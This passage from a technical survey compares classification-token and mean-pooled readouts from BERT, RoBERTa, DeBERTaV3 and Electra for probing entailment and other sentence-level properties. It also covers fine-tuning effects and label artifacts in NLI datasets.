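Fine-tuning BERT on CoLA raised the classification token's score on word order, but the mean of the word vectors gained less than a third as much. If the token's gain came only from new knowledge of word order, that knowledge should also show up in the word vectors. Fine-tuning also rarely raised the token's score above what the mean of the original pretrained encoder already achieved. Mosbach and colleagues infer that part of the gain comes from the token drawing more on information the encoder already had.

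The mean starts from a higher accuracy than the classification token, so it may have less room to improve. This could explain some of the difference on swapped words, where BERT's scores are already high. It less convincingly explains the results for RoBERTa after RTE, where the token gained 3.27 points on swapped clauses and the mean fell slightly.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for the cause in RoBERTa's attention weights. They fine-tuned it on CoLA twice, once with a classifier on the first token and once with a classifier on the mean. They measured the entropy of the first token's attention, −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ, which is zero if all the weight is on one token and highest if the weight is spread equally. With the classifier on the first token, entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. With the classifier on the mean, it changed little, and in the last layer it fell. The first token thus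 draws on more of the sentence when the classifier depends on it, though entropy doesn't measure what information the token collects.

The losses after SST-2 differ in that both readouts got worse. Sentiment training may have removed word-order information from the upper layers, or only changed it into a form that a linear probe can't separate. Mosbach and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

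### Why RoBERTa's token is weak

Before any fine-tuning, RoBERTa's classification token was much worse than BERT's or ALBERT's for detecting swapped clauses, even though the average of RoBERTa's token vectors was the best of all the readouts on that task. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the token's weakness to pretraining, since BERT and ALBERT had a sentence-level objective that used the classification token and RoBERTa had none.

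If this is the whole explanation, every encoder without such an objective should have a weak classification token. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) addresses a different question, but its data can test this. Nastase and Merlo trained linear probes on four encoders using FlashHolmes, a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. They used the multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the models differ somewhat from those in the earlier study. The maximum score is 1.

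| Encoder | Sentence-level objective | Morphology, token | Morphology, mean | Syntax, token | Syntax, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | yes | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.705 | 0.752 |
| RoBERTa | no | 0.339 | 0.667 | 0.435 | 0.723 |
| DeBERTaV3 | no | 0.740 | 0.871 | 0.622 | 0.795 |
| Electra | no | 0.878 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.819 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 fit the prediction, but Electra doesn't. Electra was pretrained without a sentence-level objective, yet its classification token scores almost as close to its averaged tokens as BERT's does. Its pretraining task, spotting replaced words, can't fully explain this, because DeBERTaV3 shares that task and has a much larger gap between the two scores. Lacking a sentence-level objective therefore makes a weak classification token more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

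RoBERTa's very low averages also need care, because some of the scores behind them may come from probes that failed to fit. On many of the two-way tasks, its token scores about 0.33. A probe that always gives the same answer would also get this F1 score, averaged over two equally common answers. But the token does much better on the SentEval tasks in the same benchmark, scoring 0.804 for swapped words and 0.614 for swapped clauses, compared with 0.850 and 0.628 for the mean, which shows that its vector contains usable information about the sentence.

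### Which tokens hold the answer

A good score on the mean token vector shows that the information is somewhere among the tokens. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, traced this information to particular tokens. They trained probes on the mean token vector from each layer of BERT-base, leaving out the classification token, and then calculated how much each token contributed to the probability of the correct label. A token's contribution is the dot product of its vector with the gradient of that probability with respect to the mean.

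For most tasks, a few tokens account for much of the result:

- **Sentence length:** in the upper layers, the separator and the final full stop contribute most, because their vectors keep some trace of their position.
- **Tense and number:** the word endings "-s" and "-ed", which BERT often splits off as separate tokens, matter most for tense. For the number of the object, the "-s" ending and articles such as "a" do. After the initial layers, BERT's vectors for "-s" separate into one cluster for plural nouns and another for present-tense verbs, and the distinction is clear in the higher layers.
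- **Swapped words:** the two words that changed places contribute most.
- **Swapped clauses:** the conjunction between the clauses, "and" or "but", has one of the highest contributions.

The last case is the most relevant to entailment, because the label depends on how two stretches of text fit together. Mohebbi and colleagues compared each token's vector before and after swaps such as the one that turns "the glass broke and i cut myself" into "i cut myself and the glass broke". The conjunction's vector changed considerably, while the others hardly changed. Across layers, the size of this change followed the probe's accuracy. This comparison involves no trained classifier, so the probe did not create the pattern. They also retrained the probes on a tenth of the data, and the tokens' contributions stayed similar.

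An encoder can therefore represent a relation between two clauses at one position in the middle of the sentence. A probe that reads only the classification token will miss the relation unless attention has copied it to that token. Mohebbi and colleagues' comparison of the two readouts suggests when this happens. For each layer, they subtracted the classification token's scores, taken from the set-up of Jawahar and colleagues, from the scores for the averaged tokens, giving differences in percentage points.

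| Layer | Swapped words | Object number | Tense | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | +7 | +5 | +2 |
| 3 | +19 | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 | +8 | +6 | −1 | +2 |
| 9 | +4 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | +4 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| 12 | +2 | +5 | 0 | −3 |

At layer 3, the mean is 19 points ahead on swapped words because the representations of the affected words already encode the error, while the classification token's doesn't yet. By layer 12 the lead is only two points. On swapped clauses, the classification token is slightly better from layer 8 on. Nastase and Merlo's figures for multilingual BERT agree, with 0.649 for the token and 0.623 for the mean. Mosbach and colleagues report that the mean was generally better on all three tasks, but they too found only small differences for BERT on this one.

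Dilution is a plausible reason for the reversal. Averaging over a sentence of 20 tokens shrinks a change in the conjunction's vector to a twentieth of its size, while an attention head can put most of its weight on that token.

Some sentence-level properties can be decoded from almost any token, so the choice of readout matters little for them. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, probes for sentence constructions worked almost equally well at every position, and slightly better at the verb and the classification token.

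### Distance between vectors and shared information

Nastase and Merlo compared the classification token's vector with the average of the token vectors for 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. If the two vectors contain the same information, they might be expected to point in similar directions. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two vectors were almost at right angles in Electra and DeBERTaV3 but close together in RoBERTa.

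Electra's two readouts get almost equal probe scores even though they point in unrelated directions. RoBERTa's readouts are similar, but their probe scores differ widely. Cosine similarity combines all dimensions in a fixed way, whereas a probe can use the combination of dimensions that matters for its task. Researchers who compare sentence vectors only by cosine can therefore underestimate what the classification token contains.

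Equal scores could still come from different information in the two vectors. To check this, Nastase and Merlo built a test from 4,004 English sentences with 14 phrase patterns, which differ in the number of prepositional phrases and in which phrases are singular or plural. A small network compressed a sentence's vector to five numbers, then had to produce a vector closer to that of another sentence with the same pattern than to those of seven sentences with different patterns. The researchers trained the network on one readout and tested it on another. The table lists the F1 scores.

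| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | 0.896 | 0.789 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.997 |
| Mean | Token | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
| Token | Mean | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.130 | 0.971 |

A network trained only on averaged tokens worked just as well on classification tokens for BERT and Electra, and to a lesser degree for RoBERTa. Both readouts must therefore encode the phrase pattern in the same way, at least in the dimensions the network uses. DeBERTaV3 fails with both, although its averaged token does well on FlashHolmes.

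In the first and third rows, the network was tested on the same vectors from BERT's classification token. It scored 0.896 when trained on tokens and 1.000 when trained on means. The test vectors therefore contained all the information needed for a perfect score, but the network trained on tokens did not learn to use it. A low probe score can come from difficulty in training the probe, even when the information is present in the test vectors.

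This result applies to simple artificial sentences. The pattern can be detected almost anywhere in them, since a randomly chosen word gave scores as high as the mean. The result may not extend to entailment, which depends on word meanings and world knowledge as well as phrase structure.

### When the token is a fair readout for NLI

Most of these comparisons use single sentences, and Ma and colleagues' entailment tasks encode the two sentences separately. With separate encoding, the premise's classification token must preserve any detail that might matter, because the encoder processes the premise without the hypothesis. BERT's pretraining does not reward such a complete summary.

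Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, examined what the pooled output contains. Across 6,507 sentences, a single direction accounted for more than half of the variation in the vector's 768 numbers, and three directions accounted for 76%. The main directions were related to sentence length, rare words and the kind of text, such as headings, short replies or quoted speech. They conclude that the vector suits next-sentence prediction and that meaning plays little part in it. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a probe can also use directions in which the vectors vary little. But their result helps explain why the token does so badly on similarity.

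Some experimental designs limit how well both readouts can perform. *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026) studies how to combine the token vectors of frozen models. In its formula for entailment, a linear classifier receives the two sentence vectors joined together, without their difference or product, so it can't compare the sentences to see whether they match.

Joint encoding removes most of these difficulties. The classification token can attend to both sentences and only has to represent one relation between them, as in BERT's next-sentence task. On a next-sentence probe in FlashHolmes, BERT's classification token scored 0.615 and the mean of its token vectors scored 0.429. Most readouts of the other encoders also scored 0.429, probably because their probes always gave the more common answer. The mean therefore isn't always the stronger readout, and it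 can miss a relation that pretraining has trained the encoder to store in the first position.

Results from question answering also favour processing the two texts together. On InsuranceQA, where a system must pick the right answer to a question about insurance, Ma and colleagues' separately encoded BERT vectors put a correct answer first 44.9% of the time. A BERT that read the question and answer together did so 78.3% of the time. But they had also fine-tuned this second model on the task, so the gap can't be attributed to joint encoding alone.

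None of these studies compares the two readouts on jointly encoded entailment pairs, so the size of the difference on such pairs is unknown. The token is a fair choice for BERT if the encoder reads both sentences together and the probe covers all layers, especially the later ones. It can still score low, because next-sentence prediction, the task BERT's token was pretrained on, is much easier than NLI. For RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, a low score on the token alone is weak evidence about the encoder, and a probe on the mean of the same layer is a necessary check. If the mean scores clearly higher, the encoder has information about the relation that the token lacks or that the probe couldn't find there. If both score low, the encoder may still represent the relation in a form that neither linear probe can read.

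## What sentence-level probes show that token-level probes miss

A different readout can uncover information that the classification token lacks, but the label a probe predicts matters just as much. Many probes of BERT-style encoders predict token-level labels such as part of speech, and usually score high. An encoder could score 100% on all of these tasks without distinguishing entailment from contradiction.

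### Same word labels, opposite entailment label

The premise "Only two of the five guests from Paris danced" entails the hypothesis "Some guests from Paris danced." If "some" becomes "all", the hypothesis contradicts the premise. The usual token-level labels for the hypothesis are the same in both cases:

| Word | Part of speech | Grammatical function | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some / All | determiner | modifies "guests" | none |
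| guests | noun | subject of "danced" | none |
| from | preposition | introduces "Paris" | none |
| Paris | proper noun | modifies "guests" | place |
| danced | verb | main verb | none |

A classifier given only these labels would receive identical inputs for the two pairs, so it would get at least one wrong. A finer tag set can sometimes separate the two words. The Penn Treebank scheme, for example, tags "all" in "all the guests" as a predeterminer. But that tag wouldn't settle the entailment label either, because "all" fits the premise "All five guests from Paris danced".

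If the hypothesis says "sang" instead of "danced", the label is neutral with either quantifier. The label is a property of the sentence pair rather than of any single word, because it depends on how "all" relates to "only two of the five" and on whether both sentences describe the same guests doing the same thing.

When BERT encodes the premise and hypothesis together, its vector for the word "all" may well contain information about the premise. The labels for a part-of-speech probe don't train it to use that information, because it doesn't help predict the tag.

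### Edge probing

*What Do You Learn From Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a common design for token-level tests. Edge probing treats a linguistic annotation as a graph whose labelled edges connect spans of words. The probe receives the frozen vectors of one or two spans and predicts the label. For example, given the spans "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John", the probe should predict the label for the one who does the pushing.

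The probe uses learned attention weights to merge the vectors within each span into a single vector. It joins the span vectors and passes them through a two-layer network, which outputs a separate probability for each possible label. The probe reads only the vectors within the spans, so anything it detects about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

Tenney and colleagues restricted their probes to spans partly to avoid a problem with whole-sentence vectors. If a probe succeeds on a vector pooled from all the words, it is hard to tell whether the information was in the words of interest or elsewhere in the sentence. That is a good reason to use spans for parts of speech or semantic roles. But entailment often has no single span of interest, so restricting the probe to spans would remove some of the information needed to predict it.

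The suite covers eight kinds of task. The table compares the F1 scores of probes on BERT-base with those of probes on its input word vectors, which don't change with context. The BERT probes used a learned mixture of all the layers.

| Task | Word vectors only | BERT-base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
| Named entities | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |
| Phrase type | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 |
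| Grammatical dependencies | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Semantic roles | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 |
| Proto-roles (e.g. whether the subject is aware) | 79.2 | 86.1 | 6.9 |
| Relations (e.g. cause and effect) | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 |
| Coreference, Winograd-style | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 |

A probe can identify most parts of speech and entities from the word alone, and much of the remaining information comes from neighbouring words. Tenney and colleagues tested this on ELMo, an earlier encoder built from recurrent networks, by giving the word-only probe access to two words on each side. On average, this closed 79% of the gap between the word-only probe and the full encoder. Even the large gain on relations comes partly from vocabulary, since a word like "caused" indicates a cause-effect relation. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to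 the word-only probe recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain on that task.

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, found something similar for BERT. Their probes predicted a word's semantic class, such as whether "Apple" means a company or a food. A few words on either side provided most of the benefit of context, and longer contexts helped only slightly. An entailment probe can't rely on such a narrow window, because the relevant words are in two different sentences.

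The Winograd-style task is the most like inference in the suite. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader needs to know why people entertain to link "they" to the characters. BERT-base did almost no better than its word vectors. BERT-large reached 61.4, with a confidence interval of about ±6 points. A probe on word spans can therefore test difficult semantic judgements if the label requires them. High scores on the other tasks don't show that an encoder can make such judgements.

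### Depth profiles for words and sentences

Token-level and sentence-level labels also first become readable at different depths. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trained linear probes on each layer of RoBERTa-base, so the two kinds of label can be compared within one encoder. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer. The last column gives the share of the rise from layer 0 to the peak that the probes had reached at layer 1.

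| Task | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Peak (%) | Peak layer | Layer 12 (%) | Share of rise by layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.8 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 4 | 96.9 | 88% |
| Dependencies | 66.9 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 4 | 84.7 | 77% |
| Named entities (F1) | 53.5 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 6 | 73.5 | 76% |
| Sentiment | 80.8 | 81.5 | 87.7 | 7 | 84.3 | 10% |

Part-of-speech accuracy is nearly flat from layer 1, varying by only 0.8 points over the remaining layers. Sentiment accuracy hardly improves at layer 1 and peaks at layer 7. The exact position of that peak is uncertain because the scores for layers 5 to 8 are within 0.9 points of each other, and the sentiment development set of 872 sentences gives a standard error of about 1.1 points.

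The sentiment probe used the average of the word vectors, not the classification token, so its curve shows when sentiment becomes readable somewhere among the words. The curve for RoBERTa's weaker classification token could look quite different. Sentiment is also a much easier sentence-level label than entailment. The average of the layer-0 vectors, which contain no context, already gives 80.8%, because words such as "terrific" and "dull" reveal so much about sentiment.

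Part-of-speech accuracy declines slightly after layer 4, and Hewitt and colleagues developed a method to find out what the encoder loses there. They train one probe on the layer-0 vector B joined to a vector of zeros, and another on B joined to the vector φ from a deeper layer. The contribution of the deeper layer is the difference in performance:

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

Both probes include B, so comparing them measures only what the deeper layer adds to B. When B was included, part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97.7% from layer 4 to layer 11. The later layers therefore lose some information about which word is present but keep the information about its part of speech that comes from context. Including B did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment, so the loss of word identity does not explain why sentiment peaks later.

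In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) report evidence for a similar division that doesn't depend on probes. They call a token a repelling magnet if other tokens' vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if those vectors tend to be long. In BERT's early layers, the repelling magnets are mostly function words such as "the". Replacing them with zeros cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but largely spared sentiment analysis. Removing attracting magnets in late layers hurt sentiment analysis more than part-of-speech tagging.

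The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a part-of-speech tagger has to label every word, including those whose vectors the researchers erased, while a sentiment classifier doesn't need "the". None of the tasks was entailment. The results match the probes in that part of speech depends more on early layers and sentiment more on late ones, but they don't show where an encoder compares two sentences.

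The peaks in late layers that Batra and colleagues found on sentence-pair tasks are more relevant to that comparison. A layer chosen for its part-of-speech score would usually be a poor choice for an entailment probe.

### Token-level scores after training on entailment

If token-level probes measured the information entailment requires, their scores should change when an encoder learns the task. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, tested this with edge probes. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI to 83.3% accuracy, then froze it and trained new probes for the eight tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on question answering and on dependency parsing (predicting the grammatical links between words).

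The table gives the original BERT's F1 scores and the change in points for each alternative. The last two columns are baselines, one using only BERT's input word vectors and the other using a BERT with random weights.

| Task | Original BERT | After MultiNLI | After parsing | Word vectors only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
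| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +4.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.67 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

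All eight scores fell after training on MultiNLI, by 0.17 to 2.18 points and by 0.68 on average. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting point changes scores by about 0.7 points, so only the drop on phrase type clearly exceeds this variation. The fact that all eight fell suggests a small real loss, although the scores aren't independent because they come from the same fine-tuning.

The parsing column shows that the probes can detect a change when fine-tuning teaches something close to their labels. The phrase-type score rose by 4.35 points after training on parsing. Training on question answering, like training on MultiNLI, mostly lowered the scores, by 2.90 points at most.

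Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe, which tests whether distances between word vectors match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix B and measures the squared distance between words i and j as

(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

This probe did slightly worse after BERT was trained on MultiNLI, mainly at the last layer, but better from about layer 5 onwards after it was trained on parsing. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget its grammar, even though earlier studies found that fine-tuned models often fail to use grammar in their answers.

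The contrast with entailment scores is large. In *AdapterFusion*, fine-tuning beat a simple classifier on frozen BERT-base by almost 30 points on MultiNLI, while the token-level scores here barely move and, if anything, fall. These figures come from two studies with different set-ups, but no plausible correction would make the changes similar in size. **A set of token-level probes would give almost no sign that the encoder had learned to judge entailment.**

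### Why the scores stay so stable

Stable scores don't mean that the word vectors stayed the same. Suppose fine-tuning multiplied every vector h by an invertible matrix A. A linear probe with weights r on the old vectors could be replaced by one with weights A⁻ᵀr on the new ones, and its scores would be identical:

(A⁻ᵀr) · (Ah) = r · h

A newly trained probe can learn these new weights, so its accuracy shows whether the information is still there but can't show whether the information's form has changed.

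Zhao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning BERT erases information or changes how it is encoded. They used probes with a hidden layer to predict semantic classes from word vectors. At layer 11, the probe scored 0.835 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the same probe scored only 0.072, but a new probe trained on the fine-tuned vectors reached 0.735. Most of the information had survived in a form that the old probe couldn't decode.

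Fine-tuning on sentiment or paraphrase detection disrupted the old probes much less. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because these tasks train the encoder only through the classification token, while tagging trains it at every word. MultiNLI fine-tuning also uses only the classification token, so the same explanation may apply. If so, much of the learning would affect what information reaches that token, which edge probes don't measure.

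Merchant and colleagues' probes may also understate the change because the edge-probing data consist mostly of single sentences from news and the web, not premise-hypothesis pairs. A comparison of the vectors themselves suggests that this difference matters.

### How much of the encoder changes

Merchant and colleagues compared the original and fine-tuned encoders with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that needs no labels or trained probe. They passed the same text through both encoders and took the vectors of 5,000 randomly chosen tokens from the same layer of each. If xᵢ is token i's vector in the original encoder and yᵢ its vector in the fine-tuned one, the score is the correlation, across all pairs of tokens i and j, between

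cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) and cos(yᵢ, yⱼ)

A set of 5,000 tokens has about 12.5 million pairs. A score of 1 means tokens that were relatively similar before fine-tuning are still relatively similar afterward. Rotating all the vectors together would leave the score at 1, so a lower score reflects a change in how the tokens relate to each other.

On Wikipedia sentences, the MultiNLI model changed the least of the three fine-tuned models, excluding the last layer, which depends heavily on the form of the task's output. Its second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original model, and its lower layers had changed very little. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

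Fine-tuning had changed the vectors considerably more on MultiNLI's own sentence pairs than on Wikipedia sentences. The pattern was similar when the researchers used only the premises, so the difference comes from the kind of text and not just from the presence of a second sentence. The edge probes therefore measured BERT on text that probably resembles MultiNLI less, where fine-tuning likely had a weaker effect. The similarity score also reflects little of the change in the vector from which the model predicts the label, because each input has only one classification token and a random sample consists almost entirely of other tokens.

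Two further experiments tested whether the changes matter for accuracy. In one, the researchers froze the lowest layers during fine-tuning and trained only the rest. MultiNLI accuracy did not drop significantly unless they also froze the last two layers. Question-answering accuracy fell once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing accuracy fell with even fewer layers frozen.

In the truncation test, Merchant and colleagues removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what was left. They report that three layers were enough for accuracy comparable to the full model's on MultiNLI, though they write in a plot caption that accuracy approaches the full model's by layer 6. They infer that most MultiNLI examples need only shallow processing. Some of that accuracy may come from clues to the label in the dataset, which a shallow model can learn without comparing the sentences.

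The truncation result does not contradict the late peaks of entailment probes. Fine-tuning can train an early layer to compare the sentences and move the result to the classification token, whereas probing a frozen encoder only tests what pretraining made readable at each layer. A late peak therefore doesn't show how many layers the comparison requires.

### Concepts tied to an entailment label

Edge probes can't show how a fine-tuned encoder organises its vectors by entailment label, because none of their labels concern entailment. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) studied this by clustering the vectors in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on MultiNLI. They then collected vectors at each layer for 9,000 training pairs, covering the classification token of every pair and up to 20 occurrences of each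 fairly common word.

The clustering algorithm starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance, until 400 remain. Yu and colleagues call each cluster a latent concept. They count a concept as tied to a label if more than 90% of its tokens come from inputs with that label. The table shows how many of the 400 concepts met this criterion at each layer, with RoBERTa fine-tuned on film-review sentiment for comparison.

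| Layer | RoBERTa, MultiNLI | XLM-R, MultiNLI | BERT, MultiNLI | RoBERTa, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 58 |
| 8 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 141 |
| 9 | 89 | 16 | 1 | 352 |
| 10 | 120 | 83 | 0 | 375 |
| 11 | 177 | 158 | 1 | 378 |
| 12 | 328 | 232 | 0 | 380 |

In RoBERTa, concepts tied to an entailment label are almost absent up to layer 7, appear in small numbers at layer 8 and make up 82% of all concepts at layer 12. For sentiment labels, the share is already 88% at layer 9. The few label-tied concepts in the lowest layers for MultiNLI are all tied to the neutral label. At layer 0 the vectors contain no context, so these concepts probably consist of words that occur mainly in neutral pairs.

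The late appearance fits Merchant and colleagues' finding that MultiNLI training mainly changes the top layers. But Yu and colleagues clustered only fine-tuned versions of these three encoders, so the counts don't show whether pretrained RoBERTa had any such concepts. The counts also don't distinguish clusters of words from clusters of classification tokens, so the 82% isn't evidence that the word vectors in general have split up by label.

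BERT's result is the strangest, because the model has no label-tied concepts at layer 12 yet gets 84.0% of MultiNLI right. This may be because the clustering uses distances over all 768 dimensions. If the label affects only a few directions and other properties vary more, the clusters will follow those other properties, while a linear classifier can still pick out the label. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that BERT may not capture the task because the task is complex, which is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. The absence of label-tied concepts is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks the label information.

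Yu and colleagues also tested whether concepts affect RoBERTa's predictions. For each input, they subtracted the average vector of the most relevant concept from the last-layer vector of the classification token. MultiNLI accuracy fell from 87.7% to 82.1%, and 8.8% of predictions changed, compared with 0.55% for random vectors of the same size. The same procedure changed 44% of predictions on sentiment classification. They suspect that the evidence for an entailment label is spread over several concepts, so removing one has less effect.

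### Sentence-level labels at ordinary words

Sentence-level information isn't confined to the classification token. The construction probes in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* also succeeded at the subject, verb, object and determiner. The four constructions were:

- **Resultative:** "She painted the wall red"
- **Caused-motion:** "He pushed the cart into the garage"
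- **Ditransitive:** "She gave him a book"
- **Way:** "He fought his way to the top"

The construction label applies to the whole clause, so its presence at the subject means attention has brought information about the rest of the clause to that word. A probe can therefore find a sentence-level property without a sentence-level readout, as long as it is trained on sentence-level labels.

The study also supports the explanation for BERT's missing concepts. It measured how well the classification tokens cluster by construction, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 perfect separation. The value was only about −0.07 at layer 4, where separation was best. Linear probes can thus exceed 90% accuracy on vectors that barely form clusters.

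The probe scores warrant caution. The dataset has only 800 sentences, all from fiction, which the researchers found by searching for part-of-speech patterns and then checked by hand. A probe might therefore recognise the search pattern, such as a possessive followed by "way", rather than the construction's meaning.

The near-chance accuracy at layer 1 is also hard to explain. If "way" counts as the object in the last construction, a probe on the object's vector should recognise that word at any layer. It would then classify a quarter of the sentences correctly and, by guessing among the other three constructions, score about 50% overall. The rise from 25% to over 90% between layers 1 and 2 may therefore be due more to the experiment than to BERT.

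*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* provides more direct evidence for entailment, since the label was readable at word positions before it reached the classification token. But the BERT model in that paper had already been trained on NLI, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone makes an entailment label readable at word positions.

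## Label clues in entailment data and the power of the probe

An entailment label describes how two sentences relate, but a probe can often predict it from the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI to fit given labels, and they phrased contradictions differently from entailments. A probe that learns these differences in wording can score well even if the encoder represents nothing about how the sentences relate. A high score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned, since a classifier with many parameters can learn a task from vectors that contain little more than which words are present.

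### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. If the label depended only on the relation between the sentences, this classifier could do no better than always predicting the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI.

In practice it does far better. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word sequences in each hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used the recurrent network InferSent. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler recurrent network, and *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.

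| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34 | 35 |
| Simple recurrent network | 64 | 51 |
| Words and two-word sequences | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| InferSent | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.6 | about 60 |

Poliak and colleagues look for the source of these scores in single words. For a word w and a label l, they calculate

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

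the share of hypotheses containing w that have the label l. Negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly suggest contradiction. Tan and colleagues found that the sequence "nobody is" in SNLI favours contradiction by 222 to 1. A worker who sees a caption about a man singing in a choir can write "nobody is singing" and move on. Neutral hypotheses often add a detail ("tall", "sad") or a purpose, and they tend to be longer. Entailed ones use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example about the two dogs, which every worker saw in the instructions and whose entailed hypothesis uses both words, encouraged the habit.

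Some frozen encoders score below these hypothesis-only baselines on MultiNLI. The classification head on frozen BERT-base in *AdapterFusion* reached 54.6%, slightly less than InferSent reached without the premise. Two of the six newer encoders that Dervishi and colleagues probed, NeoBERT at 47.9% and the modern BERT at 58.6%, also scored below the hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large. This doesn't prove that those probes used only label clues, because a fully trained network can find more clues than a linear probe on a frozen vector. A fair baseline uses the same encoder and the same kind of probe without the premise.

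For SICK, the baseline should be the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is 56.9%. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model did no better than this. The frozen BERT-base head reached 76.3%, about 19 points above the baseline. Comparing it with the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three labels would overstate the margin as 43 points.

### Clues in newer datasets

Saxon and colleagues tested ten datasets, including several whose makers had tried to remove label clues. In all ten, a model given only one sentence from each pair could beat always guessing the most common label. Hypothesis-only accuracy was still 65.3% and 57.1% on "debiased" versions of SNLI and MultiNLI, which contain machine-generated examples. CAugNLI, a small dataset with counterfactual edits that change the label, had the best result. The hypothesis-only model scored 39.0% on it, about five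 points above always guessing the most common label.

The clues go beyond particular words. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual model on English hypotheses from MultiNLI and tested it on XNLI, which contains human translations of such examples into 14 other languages. The model scored 55.0%, although the English clue words no longer appeared. Deleting "nobody" and "never" from a dataset would therefore not remove all the clues.

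They also developed a score, PECO, that measures how unevenly the labels are distributed among similar hypotheses. They feed each hypothesis alone into a model trained on sentence pairs, reduce the resulting vectors to 30 dimensions, and sort them into 50 clusters. The imbalance of cluster i is

sᵢ = ⅓ Σⱼ (P(label j) − P(label j | cluster i))²

PECO is 100 times the area under the curve that gives the share of clusters whose imbalance sᵢ is above t, as t runs from the smallest sᵢ to the largest. This area equals the average imbalance minus the smallest. SNLI scores 14 and MultiNLI about 7. SICK scores 13.9, even though RoBERTa-large was only four points more accurate on it than always guessing the most common label. A cluster can have an unusual mix of labels while its most common label is the same as the whole dataset's, and such clues don't raise accuracy.

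### Shuffled premises and hard examples

A dataset can contain clues that a particular model doesn't use. To test whether models use the clues in SNLI's hypotheses, Tan and colleagues shuffled the premises in the test set, so that each hypothesis had an unrelated premise. A model that ignored the clues should then score about 33%. ESIM, which compares the words of the two sentences, fell from 88% to 40.5%. A model that encodes each sentence separately fell only from 70% to 50%, so almost half of its lead over chance did not depend on having the right premise.

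Probes on separately encoded sentences may have the same weakness, because they give the hypothesis vector its own weights and can use a clue word directly.

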